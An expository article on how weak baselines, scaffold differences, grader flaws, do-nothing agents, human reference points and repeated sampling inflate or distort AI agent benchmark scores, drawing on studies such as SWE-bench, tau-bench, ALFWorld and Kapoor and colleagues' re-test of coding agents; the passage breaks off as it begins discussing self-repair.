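# Weak baselines and inflated claims in AI agent benchmarking

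## What an agent's benchmark score is compared with

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model (a neural network that reads and continues text) chooses at least some of the steps towards finishing a task. Researchers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading each attempt. The result is usually the percentage of tasks solved. Whether that result represents progress depends on the score of the baseline, the simpler or earlier system that the researchers chose for comparison. A weak baseline makes an ordinary agent look like an advance. The opposite error also happens, when someone runs a good model inside poor software and concludes from the low score that the model lacks an ability it has.

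### One bug, from report to grade

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user had reported that Sphinx wrongly formatted a section headed "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on. The model receives the bug report and a snapshot of the project's code, and must write a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the model has never seen. Some of these tests failed before the human developers fixed the bug and passed afterwards, so they check the repair. Others, a median of 51 per task, check that the patch has not broken anything that used to work. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

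SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for this kind of work, came close. It edited the correct function but wrote the change as though the setting were always on, so it failed a hidden test that builds the documentation with the setting off.

SWE-Llama had to do this in a single call. Jimenez and colleagues put the bug report and the relevant files into one prompt of 20,882 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the model replied with a patch without running any code. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the code that gives the model the bug report and access to tools such as a command line. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model submits a patch or reaches a limit. An agent could have built the Sphinx documentation with the setting on and then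 off, and might have caught the mistake. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and the budget is the amount of tokens, dollars, calls or time a system may use on that task.

A separate program, the evaluation harness, starts the agents, gives them their tasks, grades the results and keeps the logs. Terminology varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", while *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls it just the "harness".

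In 2023 the best model on SWE-bench, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks using a simple keyword search to find relevant files. Three years later, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in a successor benchmark. Models improved enormously in between, but the tasks and the grader were also different, and Opus 5 had 50 minutes per task and ran inside Claude Code, a scaffold that its developer builds for it. The two percentages alone therefore do not show how much of the increase is due to the model.

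### A score belongs to a configuration

A score describes a combination of model, scaffold, budget, task set and grader, and readers easily lose track of these. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on the same benchmark differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they knew that the scaffolds differed but still didn't know which number to cite.

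The scaffold affects some models' scores more than others. Dan and colleagues ran each of three models in three scaffolds on the same 642 tasks. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6% across the three, and Kimi K3's scores varied only slightly more. Inkling solved 91.6% of the tasks in a scaffold named OpenCode but 84.1% in one named Pi, so testing it only in Pi would have underrated it by 7.5 points. A low score can reflect too little elicitation, the term researchers use for the effort put into getting a model to show what it can do.

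Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold generally affects scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among leading models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. In one of their examples, SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points. The scores of six leading models in the standard scaffold spanned only 4.9 points. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human reviewers. Each run is one system's pass over all 500 tasks. Using only the runs in which each model appeared in several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models, Bulut attributed 81% of the variance in ability to the model and 14% to the scaffold.

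These findings probably conflict less than they seem to. The leaderboard Bulut used runs from October 2023 to September 2026, and a sample that mixes old, weak models with new, strong ones will almost automatically give the model a large share. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, limit their thesis to models of comparable strength. Bulut's estimate is also imprecise, because it rests on 35 runs and the interval for the scaffold's share stretches from 2% to 39%. The rest of the leaderboard adds little, because 93 of its 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and for those the model's effect can't be separated from the scaffold's.

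Someone choosing a finished product can mostly trust the order of a leaderboard, but someone who wants to know which underlying model is better often cannot. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well rankings would hold up under new test conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold, and from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

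How much a larger budget helps depends on the agent's other settings. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific tasks and also varied the model, the instructions and two other settings. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information about the task, or a capable enough model, to use it. So the scaffold that scores highest at one budget may not score highest at another.

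The choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. On the full set in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 94.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 scores 93.2%. On the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues set aside as hard, Sonnet 5 leads by 88.2% to 58.8%. Authors often test on a subset because the full set costs too much, which is reasonable as long as they report it. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi use the term "silent subsetting" for papers that don't report using a subset.

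Grader errors can also lower or raise a score. The older version of SWE-Bench Pro could not install its hidden tests if the agent had edited one of the same files, and it failed 44 runs by two models for that reason, regardless of whether the patches were good. The repaired grader failed none of them for that reason. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), by contrast, one benchmark's official scorer gave 0.648 out of 1 to an empty data file with a tidy log attached.

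A paper that credits a gain to its scaffold must therefore keep the model, budget, tasks and grader the same as in the baseline. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve machine-learning code, applies the same logic to the code an agent writes. For tasks that involve training a model, the baseline is the project's existing code. It runs on the same hardware for the same twelve hours, and the same evaluator scores it, so only the agent's edits differ.

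### The comparison points

Authors can observe all of that and still pick a feeble opponent. Eight kinds of comparison point recur in work on agents:

- An agent that does nothing useful, such as one that submits an empty answer, gets the floor score, which ought to be zero and sometimes is not.
- With one model call, the model sees the task once, without tools or a second try, and its first answer counts.
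- Under repeated sampling the same model answers the same question several times independently, and the system submits either the commonest answer (a majority vote) or the answer that a verifier, meaning a test, program or model that judges answers, scores highest (best-of-n).
- In a scripted pipeline, code fixes the order of the model calls in advance (find the file, write the patch, run the tests), so the model never chooses the next step.
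- A retrieval-only system fetches text once and answers from it, without planning or further steps, as Claude 2 did on SWE-bench in 2023.
- A minimal agent does choose its own steps, but in about the plainest scaffold that works, such as mini-swe-agent, which offers the model a single command-line tool.
- An earlier agent is a previously published system, which authors should re-run with the new system's model and budget instead of copying its old score.
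- People can attempt the same tasks, and their results mean something only alongside their skill and the time they had.

Most of these baselines are informative only in an equal-budget comparison, in which the baseline may use as large a budget as the agent. A single model call almost never uses that much, and comparing agents with a single call exaggerates their advantage the most.

### When a claim is inflated

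A claim that a design improved a score contains a number and a cause. The claim is inflated when the stated cause is false or explains less of the gain than claimed. This can happen even when the number is correct and nobody cheated.

Weak baselines were a problem in machine learning well before agents. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) found that conceptually simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 neural-network methods it was able to reproduce. The problem still exists. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), Ellington, Wang and colleagues had a language model write simple baselines for 36 recent journal studies, and these matched or beat the published deep-learning result in 12 of them.

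An invented case shows the arithmetic. An agent plans, criticises its own drafts and revises them, and it answers 60% of a set of short questions correctly. One call to the same model gets 45%, so the abstract announces a gain of 15 points from planning and self-criticism. But the agent makes five calls per question. A fair baseline may make five too: it asks the model five times and submits the commonest answer. Suppose that this scores 58%. Then

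60 − 45 = (58 − 45) + (60 − 58)

and 13 of the 15 points come from asking more than once. Two points remain to credit to the design. Even those are shaky, because on a benchmark of 500 questions the standard error of a single score near 60% is already about 2.2 points.

In this example, the gain shrinks. If the five samples had scored 60%, it would have vanished. The apparent lead of several coding agents vanished in this way when Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, compared them with plain retrying on HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems. The gain could also survive but cost far more. Repeated sampling might stall at 50% no matter how many samples one buys, while the agent reaches 60% at thirty times the cost of the best baseline. The agent's design did cause that gain, but whether it is worth having depends on the cost, which many papers don't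 report.

Kapoor and colleagues found a milder case in DSPy, a framework that tunes prompts automatically. On HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on more than one document, DSPy raised accuracy substantially over untuned prompts, but it also raised the cost because each prompt now included up to eight worked examples. When Kapoor and colleagues tuned for both accuracy and cost, accuracy stayed about the same and the running cost fell by 53% with one model and 41% with another. Such cases are visible on a chart of accuracy against cost. The systems that no other system beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier.

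Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, applied the same subtraction to nine published studies of systems in which several agents confer. The agents had beaten a single call in 123 comparisons. Of those leads, 53 fell to zero or below when the baseline was repeated samples, and 70 stayed positive.

Budgets rarely match exactly, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a rule for interpreting unequal ones. A comparison can support a gain from the agent's design only if the baseline's budget was at least as large as the agent's, and can rule one out only if the baseline's budget was no larger. If the invented agent had made ten calls per question, its 2-point lead over five samples would not show whether its design helped, since ten samples might also have reached 60%. If it had made only three calls, the lead would be evidence of a gain over that particular baseline, unless it was due to noise.

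## Do-nothing agents and human performers as reference points

An equal-budget comparison shows which of two systems did better, but not how good either of them is. For that, a reader needs two more scores on the same tasks: the floor score, which an agent gets for doing nothing useful, and the score of competent people. Many benchmarks were published with neither. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used agent benchmarks and found results for a trivial agent in only one, GAIA, which included a search engine. Six of the ten had human results, and the other four (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench and τ-bench) had neither.

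### An agent that returns nothing

τ-bench (the first letter is a Greek tau) tests agents on customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had a language model play the customer of an airline or a shop. The agent talks to this customer, follows a written company policy and uses tools to read and change a database. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the state it ought to be in. On some tasks it also checks that the agent's replies contain a required piece of text.

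Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket and refuses, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. An agent that quits at once also leaves the database unchanged, so the grader passes both. Zhu and colleagues ran such an agent, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model, passed 35% of the airline tasks.

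A second trivial agent, which printed the whole database, scored slightly higher, at 40% and 9.6%, because it also passed tasks that only check for a piece of text. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, an agent that does nothing scores lower, at 4.4%. On tasks whose right answer is "N/A", the judge model marks an empty reply as correct.

The do-nothing agent's score matters even more when measuring reliability. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, roughly the share of tasks that an agent solves in all k attempts. On the retail tasks, agents like the one built on GPT-4o fell below 25% at k = 8. A do-nothing agent behaves the same way on every attempt, so its 38% score on the airline tasks stays the same however large k is.

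Later results are hard to interpret without the do-nothing agent's score. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores for 14 models on 50 airline tasks, all in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, GPT-5 at medium effort 30% and DeepSeek R1 10%. At least seven of the 14 scored below the do-nothing agent.

### Subtracting the floor

The usual correction turns a score s and a floor f into

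(s − f) / (1 − f)

With s = 50% and f = 38%, this gives 0.12 / 0.62, or about 19%.

The formula assumes that an agent passes every task the do-nothing agent passes, plus a share t of the remaining tasks. Then s = f + (1 − f)t, and solving for t gives the correction. The same formula applies to multiple-choice exams under a different assumption, that a student knows the answers to a share t of the questions and guesses the rest, with probability f of guessing each one right.

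On τ-bench the assumption often fails. An agent that serves the customer can make the forbidden change and so fail a task that the idle agent passes. The formula would turn GPT-5's 30% into minus 13%, which is impossible for a share of tasks. It gives only a lower bound on the share of the other tasks that the agent passed. An agent can pass 19 of the 50 airline tasks by doing nothing. Without task-by-task results, we can't tell where an agent that passes 25 tasks falls between two extremes. It may have passed all 19 of these and 6 of the other 31, which is the 19% above, or failed all 19 and passed 25 of the 31, which is 81%.

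The correction is legitimate when the do-nothing score comes from the same tasks and grader, and when a working agent can be expected to also earn the points that the do-nothing agent gets. The scorer that gave 0.648 to an empty file with a tidy log comes closer to meeting these conditions, provided that the agents under test also write tidy logs. With that scorer, the correction would lower a score of 0.80 to about 0.43.

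The correction applies the same linear formula to every score, so it keeps the order of agents on one benchmark but changes how large the gaps between them look. On the airline tasks, the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 looks modest in the raw scores (44% to 54%) and larger in the corrected ones (10% to 26%).

It would be better to report the 19 τ-bench tasks separately from the rest than to drop them, because they test a useful skill: a customer-service agent ought to refuse some requests. A stricter grader could require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer about the refusal.

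Zhu and colleagues made such precautions into a checklist with three parts:

- Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Benchmark authors should fix the versions of tools, clear leftover data between runs, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and supply a solver that proves each task possible.
- Outcome validity means that a pass from the grader really indicates success. Authors should check the quality of their tests, whether guessing or listing every possible answer works, and how often a model acting as judge agrees with people.
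- Reporting covers open data and code, statistical uncertainty, the size of known flaws, and results for both people and a trivial agent.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. None satisfied every item on reporting.

### A fixed routine that solves ALFWorld

A do-nothing agent cannot reveal every way to succeed without the ability a benchmark is meant to test. ALFWorld, for example, is a set of text games about household chores, and a do-nothing agent fails tasks like "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet". Researchers have trained fairly small models to solve about 90% of the games, and have taken this as evidence that the agents act on what they observe. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, tested that interpretation with Patrol, a script that contains no language model.

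Patrol uses a table of how often each kind of object appears in each kind of place in the training games. It visits places in order of that frequency and at each stop checks only whether the target is there. Once it finds the target, it runs a fixed sequence such as take, clean, place. Patrol solved all 134 of the "unseen" test games, in 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of the 140 "seen" ones. The hand-coded expert that comes with ALFWorld solves 90.3% of the unseen games, even though it can access the game's hidden state.

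An agent can get even that one fact without reading the scene descriptions. At each step, the trained agents receive a description of the scene and a list of the actions currently allowed. The list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the bowl is in that cabinet. A version of Patrol that ignored the descriptions and used only the list still solved every unseen game. Chen and Chen then added fake "take" actions for the target at every place. The list-only version fell to 18.7%, while the version that used the descriptions stayed at 100%.

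They ran six language models through similar tests, changing one input at a time. Four had been trained on ALFWorld itself with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. PPO, GRPO and GiGPO are three reinforcement learning methods. The table gives the percentage of unseen games each model solved, for five of the six.

| Model | Normal game | Descriptions emptied | Fake actions in the list | Both changes |
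|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no ALFWorld training | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with GiGPO | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with GiGPO | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with PPO | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 |

The best agent lost only 17 points when every description was blank, so it can get most of its success from the list. But it also kept 83.6% when the list was misleading. Either input is nearly enough on its own, and we can't tell from a normal ALFWorld score which one an agent uses.

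To find out, Chen and Chen took 1,376 moments from games that the expert had solved and edited the description, the list or both so that the correct next action changed. For example, they added the target to a place where the expert had found nothing. They then measured

R = ±[P(action, given the edited input) − P(action, given the original input)]

where the sign is plus if the edit ought to make the action more likely and minus if it ought to make it less likely. An R of 1 means that the agent follows the edit completely, and 0 means that it ignores it. If adding a bowl raises the probability of taking it from 5% to 55%, R is 0.5. The 7B agent averaged 0.50 for edits to the description and 0.25 for edits to the list. For the 1.5B agent trained by the same method, the order was reversed, with 0.24 and 0.44.

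The agents also made little use of reports that an action had failed. When Chen and Chen replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens.", the 7B agent hardly changed its next step (R = 0.03). A false hint about the target's location lowered its score by 26.9 points.

Emptied descriptions and fake actions never occurred in training, so some of the lost points may reflect unfamiliar input. But an agent that still solves 74.6% of the games with blank descriptions did not need the descriptions for those games. Without the action list, no agent solved any games, but Chen and Chen caution that this was partly because the agents no longer had the exact names of the actions. The 7B agent, for instance, wrote "coffee table 1" where the game requires "coffeetable 1".

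A rise from 70% to 90% on ALFWorld is therefore weak evidence of better perception. The informative reference point for ALFWorld is the routine, which scores 100%.

### Tasks that nobody can pass

The top of the scale can be wrong too. If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, a perfect agent scores 90%, and readers may mistake the missing 10% for a weakness of the model. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, a tool that looks for such tasks automatically. It gives a language model the four parts of each task (the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and the computer set-up) and asks it to find contradictions between them.

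BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review. One task required the agent to write each drug as a SMILES string, a code for a molecule's structure, but the grading script searched for the drug's name, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. Because BenchGuard found all 12 defects itself, they can't show how many it missed.

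BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, allows a better test. Experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks, correcting 24 problems. Five models together identified 20 of these exactly, for less than $15. The best single model identified 13. The models also produced many findings that didn't match the experts' revisions. Tu and colleagues sorted through these, and only five groups looked like strong candidates for real inconsistencies. An expert still has to do that sorting, though here it took less than an hour.

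Tu and colleagues leave benchmarks of interactive tool use, such as τ-bench, to future work. Running an agent that returns nothing is still a quick and almost free check on these benchmarks.

### How researchers make a human baseline

Most authors use human performance as the upper reference point. They have to decide whom to recruit, how many people to test, what to pay them, how long to give them and which tools to allow. Each decision can change whether an agent appears "better than humans". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they had. It also calls for a description of any differences between the human and AI tests, and an explanation if there is no human baseline.

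Few authors report that much. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that process images. Of the 49 that had a human baseline, only one stated a time limit. These benchmarks don't test agents, but a time limit matters at least as much for agent tasks, which can take hours.

The fewer people a benchmark tests, the less precisely it can compare agents with them. *SlackBench* (2026), which tests agents on collaborative software projects, reports a human accuracy of 84.5% from three researchers, with a 95% interval from 77% to 92%. That result would not show that an agent scoring 80% was worse than people. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which agents build software for a simulated business user, had two people attempt each task. Its agent trailed the better of the two on most tasks, but neither the agent nor the people were consistently ahead overall. Whether the agent "loses to humans"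 depends on whether it is compared with the better attempt or the average.

In both benchmarks, the people could use AI assistants such as Claude Code. That makes sense for testing whether an agent can replace a professional working as professionals now do. But it doesn't measure how well people perform without AI, and an agent that scores below a person with an assistant may still beat that person without one.

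The blog post *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid its participants extra for speed or success, and that some gave up. A bonus for speed probably shortens the times of people who finish, but it may also lead others to abandon tasks they could have solved with patience.

The time allowed for a task can reverse the ranking of agents and humans. The best-known case is RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research that Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents of that time made quick gains and then levelled off, while people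 kept benefiting from extra hours. Whether a study found that AI had overtaken researchers could therefore have depended on the time limit it chose.

Even an equal time limit doesn't make the effort equal. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from programming contests on hard optimisation problems, entered an agent in a live contest, where it came 154th. The agent had the same hours as everyone else, but ran two searches in parallel and aimed for 50 new candidate programs at each expansion, a rate at which no human contestant can write programs.

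ALE-Bench also shows that using the human reference as the pass mark can hide differences between the top models. Its official score, the average contest performance over 40 problems, separates the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, regraded the same runs, counting a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten tied. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant, and the new grading did not record by how much.

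A stricter pass mark didn't solve the problem. When Dong and colleagues required a run to match the contest winner, the newest models separated into two groups, but 89% of the models released before 2026 scored zero on every problem. Median human performance is a sensible reference point on a continuous scale, but using it as a pass mark hides progress once most good agents are above it.

### People as the measure of task length

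METR instead uses people to measure how difficult tasks are. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed experts on each task and then defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though the model itself may work for more or less time than that.

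The choice of human performers also affects a model's measured time horizon. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its reference person to a new hire or a freelance contractor with little knowledge of the project. Someone who had maintained the code for years would usually finish sooner, so the same model would have a shorter horizon if measured against that person.

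METR's method of averaging human times has the opposite effect. For each task, it takes the mean of only the successful attempts. If three people finish in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, the recorded time is two hours, and the task looks easier than it was. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the failed attempts included, and the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. By this measure, METR's method had made the models look weaker. People also differ greatly in speed, and a systematic error as large as the spread between them would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

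The estimated rate at which horizons grow is more reliable than their estimated level. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. An untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, which could change the doubling time as well.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take humans two. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

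By early 2026, few tasks with good human timings were still hard enough to test the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that METR, where Cotra works, had guessed more of the human times for its longest tasks than it had measured. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than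 at coding.

Newsroom America reports that models did worse than humans when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The second result needs its own human baseline, since it would mean less if the same staff also rejected most designs by people.

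## Repeated sampling as a baseline

Comparing an agent with do-nothing agents and human performers places its score on a scale but doesn't explain it. The agent may score higher simply because it calls its model many times, and repeated sampling shows how much of its gain those extra calls could explain.

### Why asking again helps

A language model generates text by drawing each token at random from a set of weighted options, so its answers to the same question can differ. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and higher values make unusual tokens more common.

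Suppose that a model answers a certain question correctly with probability p. The chance that at least one of k independent answers is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 20%, this gives 67% for five answers and 89% for ten.

The second answer adds p(1 − p) to the chance of success. That is 25 percentage points when p is 50%, but less than 5 when p is 5% or 95%. The survey *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same pattern for whole benchmarks. Extra samples help most between the extremes, because a model that is too weak mostly repeats its failures and a very strong one has little left to gain.

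A benchmark average doesn't show how much repeated sampling will help. A model that scores 50% might have an even chance of solving each question, in which case a second sample raises the expected score to 75%. It might instead solve half of the questions every time and the rest never, in which case more samples don't help.

### From many answers to one score

The most widely used measure of repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test OpenAI's Codex models on HumanEval, the set of 164 short programming problems that they had written for the purpose. To estimate pass@k they drew more answers than k (n = 200 for each problem), counted the c correct ones and calculated

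pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the share of possible draws that contain no correct answer.

With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the earlier formula instead gives 44%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because (1 − p)^k curves upwards, so underestimating p raises its value by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

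Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is right. Finding that answer may require the answer key, so a high pass@k doesn't mean that a user would receive a correct answer. Chen and colleagues found that their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program was correct for 77.5%. When they picked one program per problem without running the tests, choosing the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5%. That is about seven points above the single-sample score, compared with about 40 points when any correct sample counted.

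Best-of-n uses a verifier to choose among the sampled answers. If the verifier can only accept or reject answers, the system can save money by stopping at the first one that passes.

Majority vote needs no verifier, but it needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It is little use for software patches, because two correct patches rarely match line for line. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its accuracy was 56.5% when it always chose the most likely token and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 samples. The much weaker UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

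Wang and colleagues argue that voting works because different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. A vote can therefore succeed even when most samples are wrong. If a model is right 30% of the time and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10% of samples, the right answer will almost surely win a large vote. But if 40% of samples give the same wrong answer, that answer will win, and taking more samples makes this more certain.

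### Retrying against three coding agents

Kapoor and colleagues made repeated sampling a standard objection to agent papers when they re-tested LDB, LATS and Reflexion, three agents from HumanEval's public leaderboard. A HumanEval problem describes a function and usually includes a few example tests, while a separate set of tests grades the result. Each agent runs the model's first program on example tests. If it fails, LDB has the model debug the program by following its execution step by step, LATS searches through a tree of alternative programs, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again.

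Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with a single model call and with three simple baselines. Each baseline submits the first program that passes the example tests:

- Retry sends the same prompt up to five times at temperature zero, which can help because models are not fully deterministic even then.
- Warming also makes up to five calls but raises the temperature as it goes, from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5.
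- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and after each failure moves to the next of GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and GPT-4.

They ran every system five times on all 164 problems. The table shows the mean, lowest and highest accuracy across the five runs, and the mean cost per run at April 2024 prices.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Range over five runs | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
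| GPT-4, single call | 89.6 | 87.8–90.9 | 1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0 | 91.4–92.7 | 2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2 | 92.1–93.9 | 2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | 84.1–85.4 | 0.27 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writes and debugs | 93.3 | 92.1–94.5 | 6.36 |
| LDB, Reflexion writes, GPT-4 debugs | 92.9 | 91.5–95.1 | 7.26 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs | 91.0 | 89.0–92.1 | 2.19 |
| LDB, Reflexion writes, GPT-3.5 debugs | 88.9 | 86.6–91.5 | 4.19 |
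| LDB, GPT-3.5 writes and debugs | 80.2 | 78.7–82.9 | 0.63 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8 | 86.0–90.9 | 3.90 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0 | 82.3–91.5 | 134.50 |

The best agent, LDB with GPT-4 in both roles, scored 3.7 points higher than a single GPT-4 call, and warming scored 3.6 points higher. The 0.1-point difference between LDB and warming is less than one problem per run, and Kapoor and colleagues found no significant gap in accuracy. Reflexion and LATS scored slightly below a single GPT-4 call, though the ranges overlap.

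Reflexion cost 59% more than warming. The version of LDB that its developers had rated best, in which Reflexion writes the code and GPT-3.5 debugs it, cost 71% more, and LATS cost about 55 times as much. Warming is cheap because it stops once a program is good enough, and the first one usually is, so allowing up to five calls cost only about a quarter more than making one. One version of LDB cost less than warming but was 2.2 points less accurate.

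Kapoor and colleagues did not weaken the agents to get this result. The two most accurate versions of LDB use GPT-4 as the debugger, a setup the LDB paper had not tried.

That paper did have a weak baseline. It reported 75.0% for a single GPT-4 call, but Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan got 89.6% when they ran the paper's own code, as they describe in *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, a blog post about the same experiment. That difference alone could account for much of LDB's apparent lead.

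The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng then made a widely noticed claim that GPT-3.5 scores 48.1% on its own and up to 95.1% "wrapped in an agent loop". The 95.1% came from LDB, where GPT-4 wrote the programs and GPT-3.5 only looked for bugs in them. The 48.1% apparently came from a report published in March 2023, and a newer GPT-3.5 with LDB's prompt scored 73.9% on a single call. In the re-test, the agent behind the 95.1% scored 88.9%, which was 0.7 points lower than GPT-4 alone.

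However, HumanEval is poorly suited to measuring the benefits of debugging or search. A single GPT-4 call already solves about 147 of the 164 problems, which leaves only about 17 where an agent could do better. Five runs show how much a score varies between runs, but not how much it would change with a different set of 164 problems. The models had also probably seen HumanEval problems in training, which would help the simple baselines. Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test with June 2023 versions of the models, and their conclusion held. Warming scored 90.6% for $3.88, and LDB with GPT-4 scored 91.2% for $9.31. But using older models only partly addresses the concern about training data, because HumanEval had been public since 2021.

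Kapoor and colleagues concluded only that the value of planning, reflection and debugging for writing code remained an open question. They wrote that these techniques might help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

### Fresh samples against self-repair

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) had already provided some evidence from harder problems. It studied one component of these agents, self-repair, in which a model reads the error message from its failed program, explains the fault and writes a corrected version. The tests used HumanEval and 300 problems from APPS, a collection that ranges from beginners' exercises to programming contests.

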